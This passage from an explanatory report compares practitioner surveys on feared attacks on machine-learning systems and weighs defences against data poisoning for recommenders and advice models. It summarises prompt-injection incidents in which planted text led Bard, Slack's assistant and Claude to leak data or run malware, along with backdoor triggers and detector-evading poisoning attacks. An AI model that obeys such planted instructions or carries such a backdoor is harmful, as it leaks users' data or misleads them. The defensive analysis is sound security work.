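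Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited through the freelancing website Upwork, about why organisations don't defend their models. One participant worked on product recommendations in banking, and several others on financial forecasts. Almost none had tested a model against attacks before releasing it, and none monitored models for attacks afterwards. Employers rarely required them to learn about such attacks, and it was often unclear whether the security team or the machine-learning team was responsible for protecting a model.

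These interviews can't establish which attack practitioners fear most. Mink and colleagues studied what stood in the way of defences, and state that they did not aim to measure how common each obstacle was. Still, if almost all of 21 people from different fields skipped the same kind of test, the practice is probably common. Freelancers may be less involved in a company's security work than permanent staff, so the findings may make organisations look less prepared than they are.

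Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals online for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. They asked the eight who had worked with neural networks which attack on such a network best fit their view of the danger. Five chose poisoning the training set with large amounts of malicious data, two chose altering inputs and one chose reverse-engineering the model. Even if the eight were a random sample, the share of all such professionals who would choose poisoning could be anywhere from about 25 to 90 per cent.

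When asked about security properties in general, respondents to the same survey ranked confidentiality and integrity together, ahead of availability. They considered information disclosure, which affects confidentiality, and data tampering, which affects integrity, the two most serious threats. The paper appeared in 2026, but the researchers recruited some respondents at a 2023 conference, so the answers may be older than the publication date suggests.

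### Rankings that cover language models

OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, ranks the main risks in applications built on large language models. OWASP (2026) reports that hundreds of experts contributed to the latest edition, which also draws on thousands of real incidents. The table shows the top seven risks on the August 2026 list, in the order given by Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

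| Risk | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency (more permissions or autonomy than the system needs) | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption (running up costs or blocking the service) | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |

Training-data poisoning ranked third in OWASP's 2023 list and has fallen one place in each edition since. But the list categorises attacks differently from the 2020 interviews. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* explains that prompt injection now covers instructions that persist in memory, which would include the promotional notes planted in AI assistants. A doctored model from a download site could count as a supply-chain risk. Some attacks that the 2020 respondents might have called poisoning therefore fall under higher-ranked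 risks.

Prompt injection can violate either integrity or confidentiality, so its first place doesn't show which of the two worries people more. An attacker starts by changing what the model does, but may do so to obtain private data. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) lists such leaks. Instructions in public documents made Google's Bard reveal users' private conversations, and instructions in public channels made Slack's assistant reveal data from private channels. In another case, a web page caused Anthropic's Claude to download and run malware, which violated integrity without leaking data.

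Disclosure of sensitive information, a loss of confidentiality, ranks second on this list, and poisoning ranks fifth. But the ranking covers only applications of language models, so it can't show whether companies that run ordinary recommenders have become less worried about fake users.

Statements from governments and companies are harder to rank, but they mention both kinds of concern. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) describes a US-organised summit on software supply chains in July 2025, where participants complained that they couldn't see what data the makers of language models had used. They also worried that companies would break contracts by training models on private data. *Unmitigated?*, a review of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes Meta's annual report on prompt injection and Mastercard on data poisoning. Such statements show that a company has considered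 a risk, but not how the risk compares with others.

### Fear, attacks and spending

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, 24 of the 139 respondents (17 per cent) said someone had circumvented one of their AI systems, but far fewer described an attack on machine learning.

| What the 24 described | People |
|---|---|
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Other security incidents, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
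| Too little detail to tell | 9 |

One of the poisoning cases came from inside the business, where partner employees who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. The respondent who reported the other case wrote only that systems had been retrained to give false output. Two of the three evasion cases were errors in self-driving vehicles' image recognition, and the respondents who reported them doubted that the errors were deliberate.

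If the respondents were a random sample, five cases out of 139 would imply that between 1 and 8 per cent of practitioners have had such an experience. The real figure could be higher, because few practitioners look for attacks, or lower, because people who have encountered an attack may be more willing to answer a survey on the subject.

Respondents who expected an attack in the next year rated poisoning and evasion as more relevant, but those who had experienced a circumvention didn't rate any attack significantly higher. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) describes poisoning as "high-impact, low-frequency". A firm can reasonably fear such an attack and still spend more on defending against a common one. For example, a 1 per cent chance of losing £10 million and a 50 per cent chance of losing £200,000 both carry an expected loss of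 £100,000.

OWASP's ranking has a similar gap. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection wouldn't make the top ten if recorded incidents were the only criterion. OWASP argues that companies work hard to stop it, so few successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) raises that possibility for many of the attacks studied in research, because most published methods depend on mathematical calculations that real attackers may not use.

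None of these studies measured budgets. The closest figure is the number of protective measures that each respondent's organisation had adopted, such as guidelines, security tests or incident response plans. Respondents who had experienced a circumvention, expected one, or had run models in production for longer reported more of these measures. Grosse and colleagues didn't test whether fear of poisoning in particular was associated with more protection, and they counted a written guideline the same as a full programme of security testing.

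### Why manipulated output might come first

Access to the training data is the explanation that practitioners' own words support best. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning, given in 14 replies, was that no outsider could reach the data. One respondent's company trained its models on clinical studies that it ran itself. Among those who took poisoning seriously, one said that many users contributed to a shared dataset. Another used AI for security, where tampering with the training data is a good way for an attacker to avoid detection.

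This explains why a recommender's operator would worry more than a hospital with its own data, but not why poisoning would worry people more than evasion. Outsiders can usually send inputs to a public model more easily than they can change its training data, yet evasion drew only two answers in 2020 and a lower average rating in the later survey.

A memorable incident such as Tay could explain that difference, since no case of evasion is as famous. Mink and colleagues include Tay in a short list of real attacks, and Kakkad and colleagues describe it as a case of a bot retraining on harmful tweets. But none of the practitioners' replies that Grosse and colleagues quote mentions Tay. Respondents' examples, such as the sabotaged labels, came from their own work. Tay may still have made the idea of poisoning familiar, but no survey has compared people who know the story with people who don't.

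Firms may also fear that manipulated output would harm customers under the firm's own name. Four respondents said poisoning would lead to wrong decisions, three mentioned financial loss and three mentioned bias. But one of those four was describing models that "inform our decisions", so the harm would reach the company first. The researchers had a category for damage to reputation, but it isn't among the common reasons they report for any attack. The financial-technology firm in the 2020 interviews is still the clearest example of this fear. A leak can damage a firm's reputation just as badly, so concern for reputation wouldn't by itself lead a firm to put integrity first.

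Legal liability has even less support as a reason to fear poisoning. The researchers report compliance as a common reason only for membership inference attacks, where three people mentioned it. One cited the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Financial advisers may think differently because they have a duty to recommend suitable products, but the survey included only about seven people from finance and insurance, which is too few to tell.

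Poisoning is also difficult to detect because a poisoned model can pass standard tests, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes. In the survey of 139 people, seven wrote that poisoning was hard to defend against, and four wrote the same about evasion. However, respondents didn't give difficulty of detection as a reason for fearing poisoning, and model theft through ordinary-looking queries can also be hard to notice.

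The wording of the questions explains more of the pattern than any of these reasons. People who chose from a list in 2020 put poisoning first, as did people who rated attacks on a questionnaire that listed poisoning first. Kakkad and colleagues asked which attack someone could carry out on a neural network, so respondents could name an attack they thought possible without fearing it. When people could name any security problem, most named something other than poisoning. But wording can't account for the seven people who brought up poisoning unprompted.

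Some of the concern may not be about attackers. Six people who considered evasion relevant said it wasn't a security problem, and one suggested that the model might have learned its training data too closely. Another described "something kind of like a poisoning attack", in which one very common family of malware had distorted a model's training because of a badly configured filter. In a passage quoted in *Unmitigated?* (2026), Mastercard similarly attributes the same kinds of error to either flawed logic or data poisoning.

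OWASP's incident data fits this interpretation. Misinformation, which includes a model's own mistakes, ranks seventh overall but is among the top risks by number of incidents. If a fund-advice model recommends the wrong product, the customer loses the same amount whether a promoter poisoned the model or its developers trained it badly. A practitioner who has often seen models fail by accident might therefore rate poisoning as a high risk because the result is familiar, even without having encountered an attacker. This would also explain why few respondents described in detail who might attack them.

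### The case for confidentiality

Practitioners gave more specific reasons for fearing leaks. Of the 45 people who explained why membership inference was relevant, 21 mentioned a data breach, which made it the most common reason for any of the four attacks. The most common reason for taking poisoning seriously was its relevance to the respondent's application, which appeared in only 10 of 69 replies.

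Respondents also linked money to model stealing more often than to poisoning. When discussing stealing, eight mentioned the loss of intellectual property, five said a competitor would profit, four mentioned financial loss and one said that training a large network is expensive. Three gave financial loss as a reason to worry about poisoning. A manager can estimate the value of a stolen model from the cost of building it, but the financial loss from poisoned output depends on who receives it and what they do next.

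Reported incidents also give more support to concern about confidentiality. Six of the 139 respondents described data breaches and five described attacks of any kind on machine learning, although the researchers couldn't tell whether the breaches involved a model. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the view of OWASP's experts on the disclosure of sensitive information also closely matches OWASP's incident records. Its second place on the OWASP list is therefore better supported than the first-place entry, where the experts' view and the records differ.

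Privacy law gives firms a reason to act before anything goes wrong. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* describes privacy threats as immediate compliance liabilities now that the EU is enforcing its AI Act. The GDPR had already made it expensive to handle personal data carelessly. Six of the unprompted answers in the survey were about complying with the law. A firm that loses customers' account details has to deal with regulators even if nobody misuses the details.

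Despite strict privacy rules in their field, the healthcare workers in the survey were no more concerned about membership inference than everyone else (p = 0.7), though with only 18 people the researchers could have missed a real difference. The workers may also have been thinking of ordinary breaches, such as a stolen database, and considered an attack through the model's answers too indirect to worry about.

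Confidentiality also matters much less to some organisations than to others. Nine people, including one whose data was already public, dismissed membership inference because their training data wasn't sensitive. Thirteen said model stealing didn't matter for their use of machine learning, seven said outsiders couldn't query their models, and three said they replaced models so often that a copy would soon be worthless. The last reason applies well to a recommender that retrains every night. A stolen copy of the savings app's model would give an outdated ranking within days, while the promoter of fund B benefits from each new round of training. The customers' financial records would stay valuable to a thief for much longer, so the same app might reasonably put integrity first for its model and confidentiality first for its data.

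## Defences, and which ones organisations put first

An operator can keep poisoned data out, limit its effect during training, or look for damage in the finished model. In their longer survey, Cinà and colleagues categorise more than 70 defences, all from research on images. In their shorter article, they warn that a defence usually stops only one attack, and that few researchers have tested defences against attackers who know how they work. Published success rates may therefore overstate how well a defence works against an attacker who has had time to adapt.

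### Limits on who can contribute

The simplest defence is access control. Cinà and colleagues advise operators to let only authorised and trusted people change or validate training data. This can stop an intruder from editing a file of fund prices, or a contractor from adding training examples without approval. It requires little beyond administration, but an attacker can get around it by bribing or impersonating someone with permission.

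A recommender can't use this defence in full, because its customers' clicks are the training data. The operator can make fake accounts more expensive, for example by checking identities or ignoring clicks from accounts less than a month old. A savings app that already verifies its customers has an advantage over a video site, because the promoter of fund B would need 50 identities rather than 50 email addresses. The promoter could still pay real customers to click, as sellers on Taobao do. A waiting period also gives honest new customers worse recommendations.

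Cinà and colleagues also suggest collecting data at random times and places. This helps against an attacker who controls one source or one period, but much less against fake accounts mixed in with real ones. If the savings app trained on a random half of its accounts, fund B's 60 shared views and fund A's 40 would fall to about 30 and 20, and B would still rank first.

### Records of where the data came from

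NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from security agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. An operator who stores the hash can later check whether anyone has altered the data. A digital signature also ties the data to whoever approved it. The guidance recommends recording every change in a signed, append-only log, so that nobody can rewrite the history unnoticed.

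These records protect data only after someone signs it, so an attacker can adapt by poisoning it earlier. If the publisher of a web dataset lists a hash for each page, a developer can detect when an attacker has bought a domain and replaced the page. But in Microsoft's example of the hacked oil-futures website, the figures were already false when they reached the buyer, so signing them on arrival would not have helped. Signing also would not expose a fake customer's clicks, because the clicks really happened.

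The records are still useful after an attack. If the savings app's operator discovers 50 fake accounts, it can use the records to find every click those accounts made and every model it trained on those clicks. Keeping such records takes storage and some flexibility is lost. NSA recommends an append-only database where feasible but acknowledges that operators may need to delete old material. Customers may also have a legal right to have their personal data erased.

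### Finding fake profiles

A detector looks for accounts that behave unlike real customers. Even an accurate one can produce mostly false alarms, because real customers greatly outnumber fakes. Suppose that 1,000 of an app's 1,000,000 accounts are fake, and a detector catches 95 per cent of fakes but wrongly flags 1 per cent of real accounts. It flags 950 fakes and 9,990 real customers, so the share of flagged accounts that are fake is

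950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 8.7%.

For half of the flagged accounts to be fake, the detector would have to flag fewer than one real customer in 1,000.

*SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares six detectors. The researchers' own detector works in two stages. The first flags accounts that closely resemble another account or that favour unpopular items. In the second stage, a language model reads the titles and descriptions of the items each flagged account chose and judges whether a real person would have chosen them together. The researchers trained this model on examples of real and fake accounts, with a larger penalty for missing a fake account than for labelling a real user as fake.

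The table shows average results against six attacks on MovieLens film ratings, with about 60 fake accounts and 6,040 real ones. The last two columns apply these rates to the test and to the app with a million accounts.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Real users flagged | Flagged accounts that are fake, in the test | Flagged accounts that would be fake, in the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect | 21.4% | 16.8% | 1% | 0.1% |
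| GAGE | 40.3% | 24.9% | 2% | 0.2% |
| DGA-MFCA | 58.9% | 10.1% | 6% | 0.6% |
| CBS | 95.0% | 1.59% | 37% | 6% |
| Llama-3-70B, a general language model | 92.7% | 0.72% | 56% | 11% |
| SemanticShield | 100% | 0.07% | 93% | 59% |

SemanticShield did far better than the older detectors, but it had trained on examples of the same six attacks. Against two attacks that were new to it, it still caught at least 96 per cent of fakes. Its false-alarm rate varied more between datasets. On Amazon clothing purchases it flagged 0.51 per cent of real users. At that rate, only about 16 per cent of the accounts it flagged in the million-account app would be fake. The researchers measured the recommender's general accuracy after removing flagged accounts, but that doesn't show how many lists still contained the target items.

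The harm from false alarms depends on how the operator responds. Freezing 9,990 real customers' savings accounts would do serious harm, whereas leaving their clicks out of one night's training would remove about 1 per cent of the honest data, and most of them would never know. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a gentler option, a system called LoRec that gives suspicious users less weight in training without removing them. False alarms may still affect some customers more than others, because a filter for unpopular items will tend to flag honest customers with unusual tastes.

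The 50 fakes that the detector misses could also be enough to promote an obscure product, even on a large service.

Attackers can adapt by making fake histories more realistic. *AlignPoison* (2026) describes an attack that queries a recommender to find sequences of items that lead naturally to a chosen product, then builds fake histories from those sequences. A 2015 detector, set to flag 1 per cent of real users, caught between 0 and 1.2 per cent of the fakes, about the same as flagging accounts at random. This appears to be the detector called CBS in the table, where it caught 95 per cent of fakes. The data and recommenders also differed between the two tests, so the more realistic histories may not explain the whole drop.

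An attacker can also alter the products' own content and leave user histories untouched. *VENOMREC* (2026) describes such an attack on recommenders that read product text and images. A filter on user histories left the target's exposure in top-20 lists almost unchanged, at 0.717 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best text filter tested reduced it only from 0.732 to 0.636.

### Training that limits each account's influence

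Some defences accept that fakes will get into the data and limit what they can do. During training, each example pushes the weights in some direction by an amount g, its gradient. The operator can set a maximum size C and use

g × min(1, C / |g|)

instead, so that no example pushes harder than C. Cinà and colleagues describe this as promising because poisoned examples tend to have large gradients. The method comes from research on privacy and also makes it harder to extract training data from the model. The cost is that the model learns more slowly from unusual but honest customers.

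An attacker can get around a limit on each account by opening more accounts. In an early experiment by Lam and Riedl, 100 fake profiles supplied a quarter of the ratings. If the site had counted no more than 134 ratings per user, the average for honest users, the fakes' share would have fallen to about 1.3 per cent, but the target film would still have received 100 top ratings.

Another approach is to train the recommender to withstand disturbance. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) presents a method called VAT, which minimises

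L(w) + λ L(w + Δ),

where L is the training loss, w is the weights, λ sets the importance of the second term and Δ is the small change that does the most damage. The recommender therefore has to keep working when its weights are slightly wrong. The researchers found that attacks were more likely to affect users whose behaviour the model already predicted well, so VAT makes Δ larger for those users. The extra term requires more computation at every training step.

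The test of VAT used Gowalla, a dataset of places that 29,858 people had visited, with 1 per cent fake users. The table shows the percentage of users whose top 50 recommendations contained a given target item. Without an attack, this percentage was zero.

| Attack | No defence | Removing unlikely clicks (StDenoise) | Detecting fraudsters (GraphRfi) | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.234 | 0.118 | 0.099 | 0.089 |
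| Bandwagon | 0.639 | 0.334 | 0.710 | 0.259 |
| Optimised (DP) | 0.231 | 0.585 | 0.228 | 0.141 |
| Optimised (Rev) | 0.718 | 1.304 | 0.564 | 0.456 |

Against the bandwagon attack, VAT reduced the number of users who saw a target from about 190 to 77. The table also shows that a badly matched defence can help the attacker. Removing unlikely clicks nearly doubled the success rate of one optimised attack and, on Yelp data, more than tripled it, from 1.8 to 6.0 per cent. The researchers report that VAT held up when they adapted one of the optimised attacks to it, but they couldn't adapt the other.

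#### A guarantee, with limits

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a mathematical guarantee against future attacks, which neither a detector nor VAT can provide. It trains many small recommenders, each on a random group of users, and combines their votes to choose each customer's list. If there are few fake accounts, many groups contain none, so the fakes can't affect those groups' votes. An item stays on the list if its lead is larger than the number of votes the fakes could change.

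On the MovieLens data, which has 6,040 users, each small recommender learned from a group of 500. If an attacker added ten fake users, about 42 per cent of the groups would contain no fakes. With 60 fakes, equal to about 1 per cent of users, that share would fall to about 0.6 per cent. Using groups of 50 would raise it to about 61 per cent, but a recommender that learns from 50 people is less accurate. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and say the guarantee may disappear when the share of fakes is large.

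Voting did little harm to accuracy. Without an attack, an ordinary item-based recommender got about 2.7 of its ten suggestions right, compared with 2.6 for the voting version. With a different base method, voting raised the number from 3.2 to 3.6. The main drawback is the computation. The researchers trained up to 100,000 small recommenders to get strong guarantees. With 500 users each, that many recommenders process about 8,000 times as many user histories as an ordinary recommender. The work can run in parallel, but a shop would have to repeat it at every retraining.

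The guarantee also doesn't prevent an attacker from promoting fund B. It covers only how many of a customer's original recommendations will survive, so if nine of ten are guaranteed, B can still take the tenth place. Jia and colleagues say that PORE covers only untargeted attacks, and they leave a limit on how many people see a promoted item to future work. The best-proven defence for recommenders therefore protects against vandals who flood the app with random ratings, but not against promoters, who have a stronger commercial motive.

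### Tests, rollback and human review

An operator can test each retrained model before customers see it. A simple test compares its accuracy with the previous model's, and Microsoft's 2019 guidance suggests rejecting training data that makes a model perform worse. This can stop indiscriminate poisoning, but it is a poor defence against attacks that promote an item, because they may barely reduce accuracy. In the SemanticShield experiments, the attacks lowered the share of MovieLens users who got an item they wanted only from 34.7 to 34.3 per cent.

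The savings app would do better to compare complete lists for a fixed panel of customers and investigate any fund that had risen sharply. Someone would notice if B's shared views jumped from 10 to 60 overnight, but the promoter could instead add one account a night for 50 nights. The app should therefore also compare each list with one from several months earlier. Staff will spend some of their time investigating funds that have become popular without manipulation.

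Downloaded weights require a different test for backdoors. Cinà and colleagues describe Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small change to the input that makes an image classifier give the same wrong answer every time. In a backdoored model, the search tends to find the trigger. It requires the weights and some clean data, and an attacker can obstruct it by adding correctly labelled examples containing the trigger to the training data. An advice model is harder to search because its trigger could be any phrase and the bad answer could be a plausible recommendation.

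When a test fails, the quickest remedy is to restore an earlier model, then isolate the bad data and retrain, as Marshall and colleagues suggest. Restoring an earlier model discards whatever the system has learned since, and it works only if someone knows when the poisoning began. An attacker who starts slowly may contaminate every version the firm has kept. Customers who clicked on an item because poisoning had raised its ranking also leave behind data that looks honest.

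As a last defence, a human can review recommendations before the customer acts on them, and can catch unsuitable ones whether an attack or an ordinary error caused them. But a reviewer who only reads the chatbot's reasoning may be persuaded by it, since only 64 per cent of people in the experiment by Greubel and colleagues chose the cheaper provider without help. A small program with a fixed formula would compare fees more reliably, because it doesn't learn from customers and an attacker can't retrain it.

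Staff cannot review every recommendation quickly enough, so a firm would probably have them check only investments above a set amount. An attacker who learned that the amount was £10,000 could target customers with £9,000 to invest. Random checks on smaller investments would make this riskier for the attacker.

### How official guidance treats poisoning

In November 2019, before Microsoft published its interviews, Marshall and colleagues called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning in the company's guidance. Their reasons were that there were no standard ways to detect and stop it and that public data nobody had checked was widely used. Neither reason concerns how often attacks happen. Four people wrote the guidance, and two of them, Andrew Marshall and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, also worked on the 2020 interviews, so the two documents are not independent evidence that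 poisoning deserves first place.

The severity ratings in the guidance also favour integrity. Targeted poisoning is rated "critical" and indiscriminate poisoning "important". Model inversion starts at "important" but becomes critical if it exposes sensitive personal data, such as a savings app's records. The guidance treats membership inference as a privacy problem and leaves the response to privacy staff. Counting only the security ratings would therefore understate a company's concern about confidentiality.

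The 2020 interviewers proposed making machine learning part of the ordinary process of writing secure software. Their suggestions included a shared catalogue of attacks, better logging, a way to score vulnerabilities, and plans for responding to incidents. The catalogue appeared later in 2020 and became MITRE's ATLAS.

Later official documents give less support to the idea that integrity comes first. The 2025 taxonomy from the US standards institute sorts attacks by whether they threaten availability, integrity or privacy, and adds misuse as a fourth category for generative models, but it doesn't rank the categories. It gives engineers a common vocabulary but places no duties on them.

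The May 2025 joint guidance on AI data covers risks from the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and drift, which is gradual, non-malicious change in the data. All three can make a model's output wrong. But only three of the ten general practices that NSA recommends (tracking sources, checking hashes and signing changes) are mainly about integrity. Four (encryption, secure storage, privacy techniques and secure deletion) are mainly about confidentiality, and the other three serve both. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) addresses the guidance particularly to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, so online shops may not have read it.

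The EU AI Act goes further because it creates legal duties. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. Makers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use must also reduce the risk that biased output becomes later training data. Recommenders have this kind of feedback loop, although most don't fall under the article.

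The Act's list of high-risk systems includes two financial uses: assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. The list does not include recommending investments or recommending products in a shop. An assistant that suggests fund B therefore falls outside Article 15 unless it also does something on the list, such as deciding who may borrow.

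The duties don't apply yet because the EU postponed them in amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply to uses on the list, including the two financial ones, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Financial-services law is the stronger reason for a firm to check what its model recommends until then, and for investment advice it will remain so afterwards.

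### What organisations deploy and what they leave to suppliers

In 2020, organisations' defences lagged well behind their stated fears. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reports that 25 of the 28 businesses the company interviewed said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. In Dark Reading's *Companies Must Assess Threats to AI & ML Systems in 2022*, Siva Kumar again said that most organisations worried about poisoned data. The article also reports Microsoft's view that most models used untrusted data, which, if both statements are right, means that companies kept taking a risk they worried about.

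More recent practice is harder to judge. The survey of 139 practitioners counted all protective measures together, so it can't show how many organisations screen training data or keep old models. Some organisations may also defend against poisoning without calling it that, as when a marketplace's fraud team deletes fake clicks.

A firm that buys its model can't use many of the defences. Cinà and colleagues explain that a customer who outsources training can't use defences that change the training process, and can't clean data that someone else controls. The customer can only test the finished model. A firm that uses a commercial assistant over the internet usually has even fewer options, because tests such as Neural Cleanse need the model's weights.

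Contracts partly fill this gap. The NSA advises buyers to consider asking suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data. The word "known" weakens the promise, because a supplier that has never checked for compromised data could honestly sign it. A better contract would require the supplier to describe its checks, report any poisoning it finds later and keep an earlier version available.

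A focus on poisoning can also draw money away from defences against easier attacks, such as editing an advice model's instructions or feeding false news to a trading agent. Marshall and colleagues warn that neglecting ordinary security makes attacks on models much easier. Strong passwords for the staff who can edit the instructions may therefore protect customers better than a sophisticated poisoning detector.

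Defences also need to cover accidental errors. Microsoft's guide to rating AI security flaws deliberately covers only malicious behaviour, which makes sense for a security team but leaves out a model's own mistakes. Microsoft's later advice on threat modelling asks teams to treat people's overreliance on incorrect output as a first-class concern. Checks on output address this concern better than a filter on training data, which addresses only part of it.

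Defences can conflict. The NSA recommends federated learning to protect privacy, but a recommender can't then run a detector such as SemanticShield on its server, because the server never receives customers' ratings. A firm that chose federated learning to prevent leaks would need another defence against fake users, such as a limit on each phone's update.

### A shop's priorities and a financial adviser's

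Many people contribute data to a shop's recommender, it is retrained often, and most of its mistakes cost little. Its operator should probably start with limits on each account, automatic removal or down-weighting of suspicious clicks, and a stored model to fall back on. False alarms are tolerable if they affect only the training data. Having staff check individual suggestions makes no sense, because each check would cost more than a poor suggestion.

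The calculation is different for an adviser. In the earlier example, a poisoned model costs 10,000 customers £1 million a year in total. Checking every customer's recommendation at £10 each would cost £100,000. Assume that the checks always work and that only one year's losses count. The checks then pay for themselves as a defence against poisoning if the chance of an attack is above 10 per cent. If customers would keep the fund for five years, the threshold falls to 2 per cent. The checks also catch innocent mistakes, which happen more often, so the real threshold is lower.

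A firm also has less reason to train an adviser on its customers' behaviour. A shop needs clicks to discover what sells, but suitable advice depends mainly on the customer's circumstances and the product's costs and risks. The firm could therefore keep clicks and ratings out of the training data altogether, which would remove the promoter's easiest way to manipulate the adviser. Its first priority would then be to control the adviser's instructions and the source of its weights, followed by fixed rules on fees and suitability. It would also keep a record of every recommendation so that it could find the affected customers.

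The savings app both sells funds and gives advice. If its assistant draws on the list of funds, which is ranked using clicks, a few fake accounts can influence advice that the firm has a legal duty to get right. The firm could protect the list as carefully as it needs to protect advice, or stop the assistant from treating a high ranking as a reason to recommend a fund.
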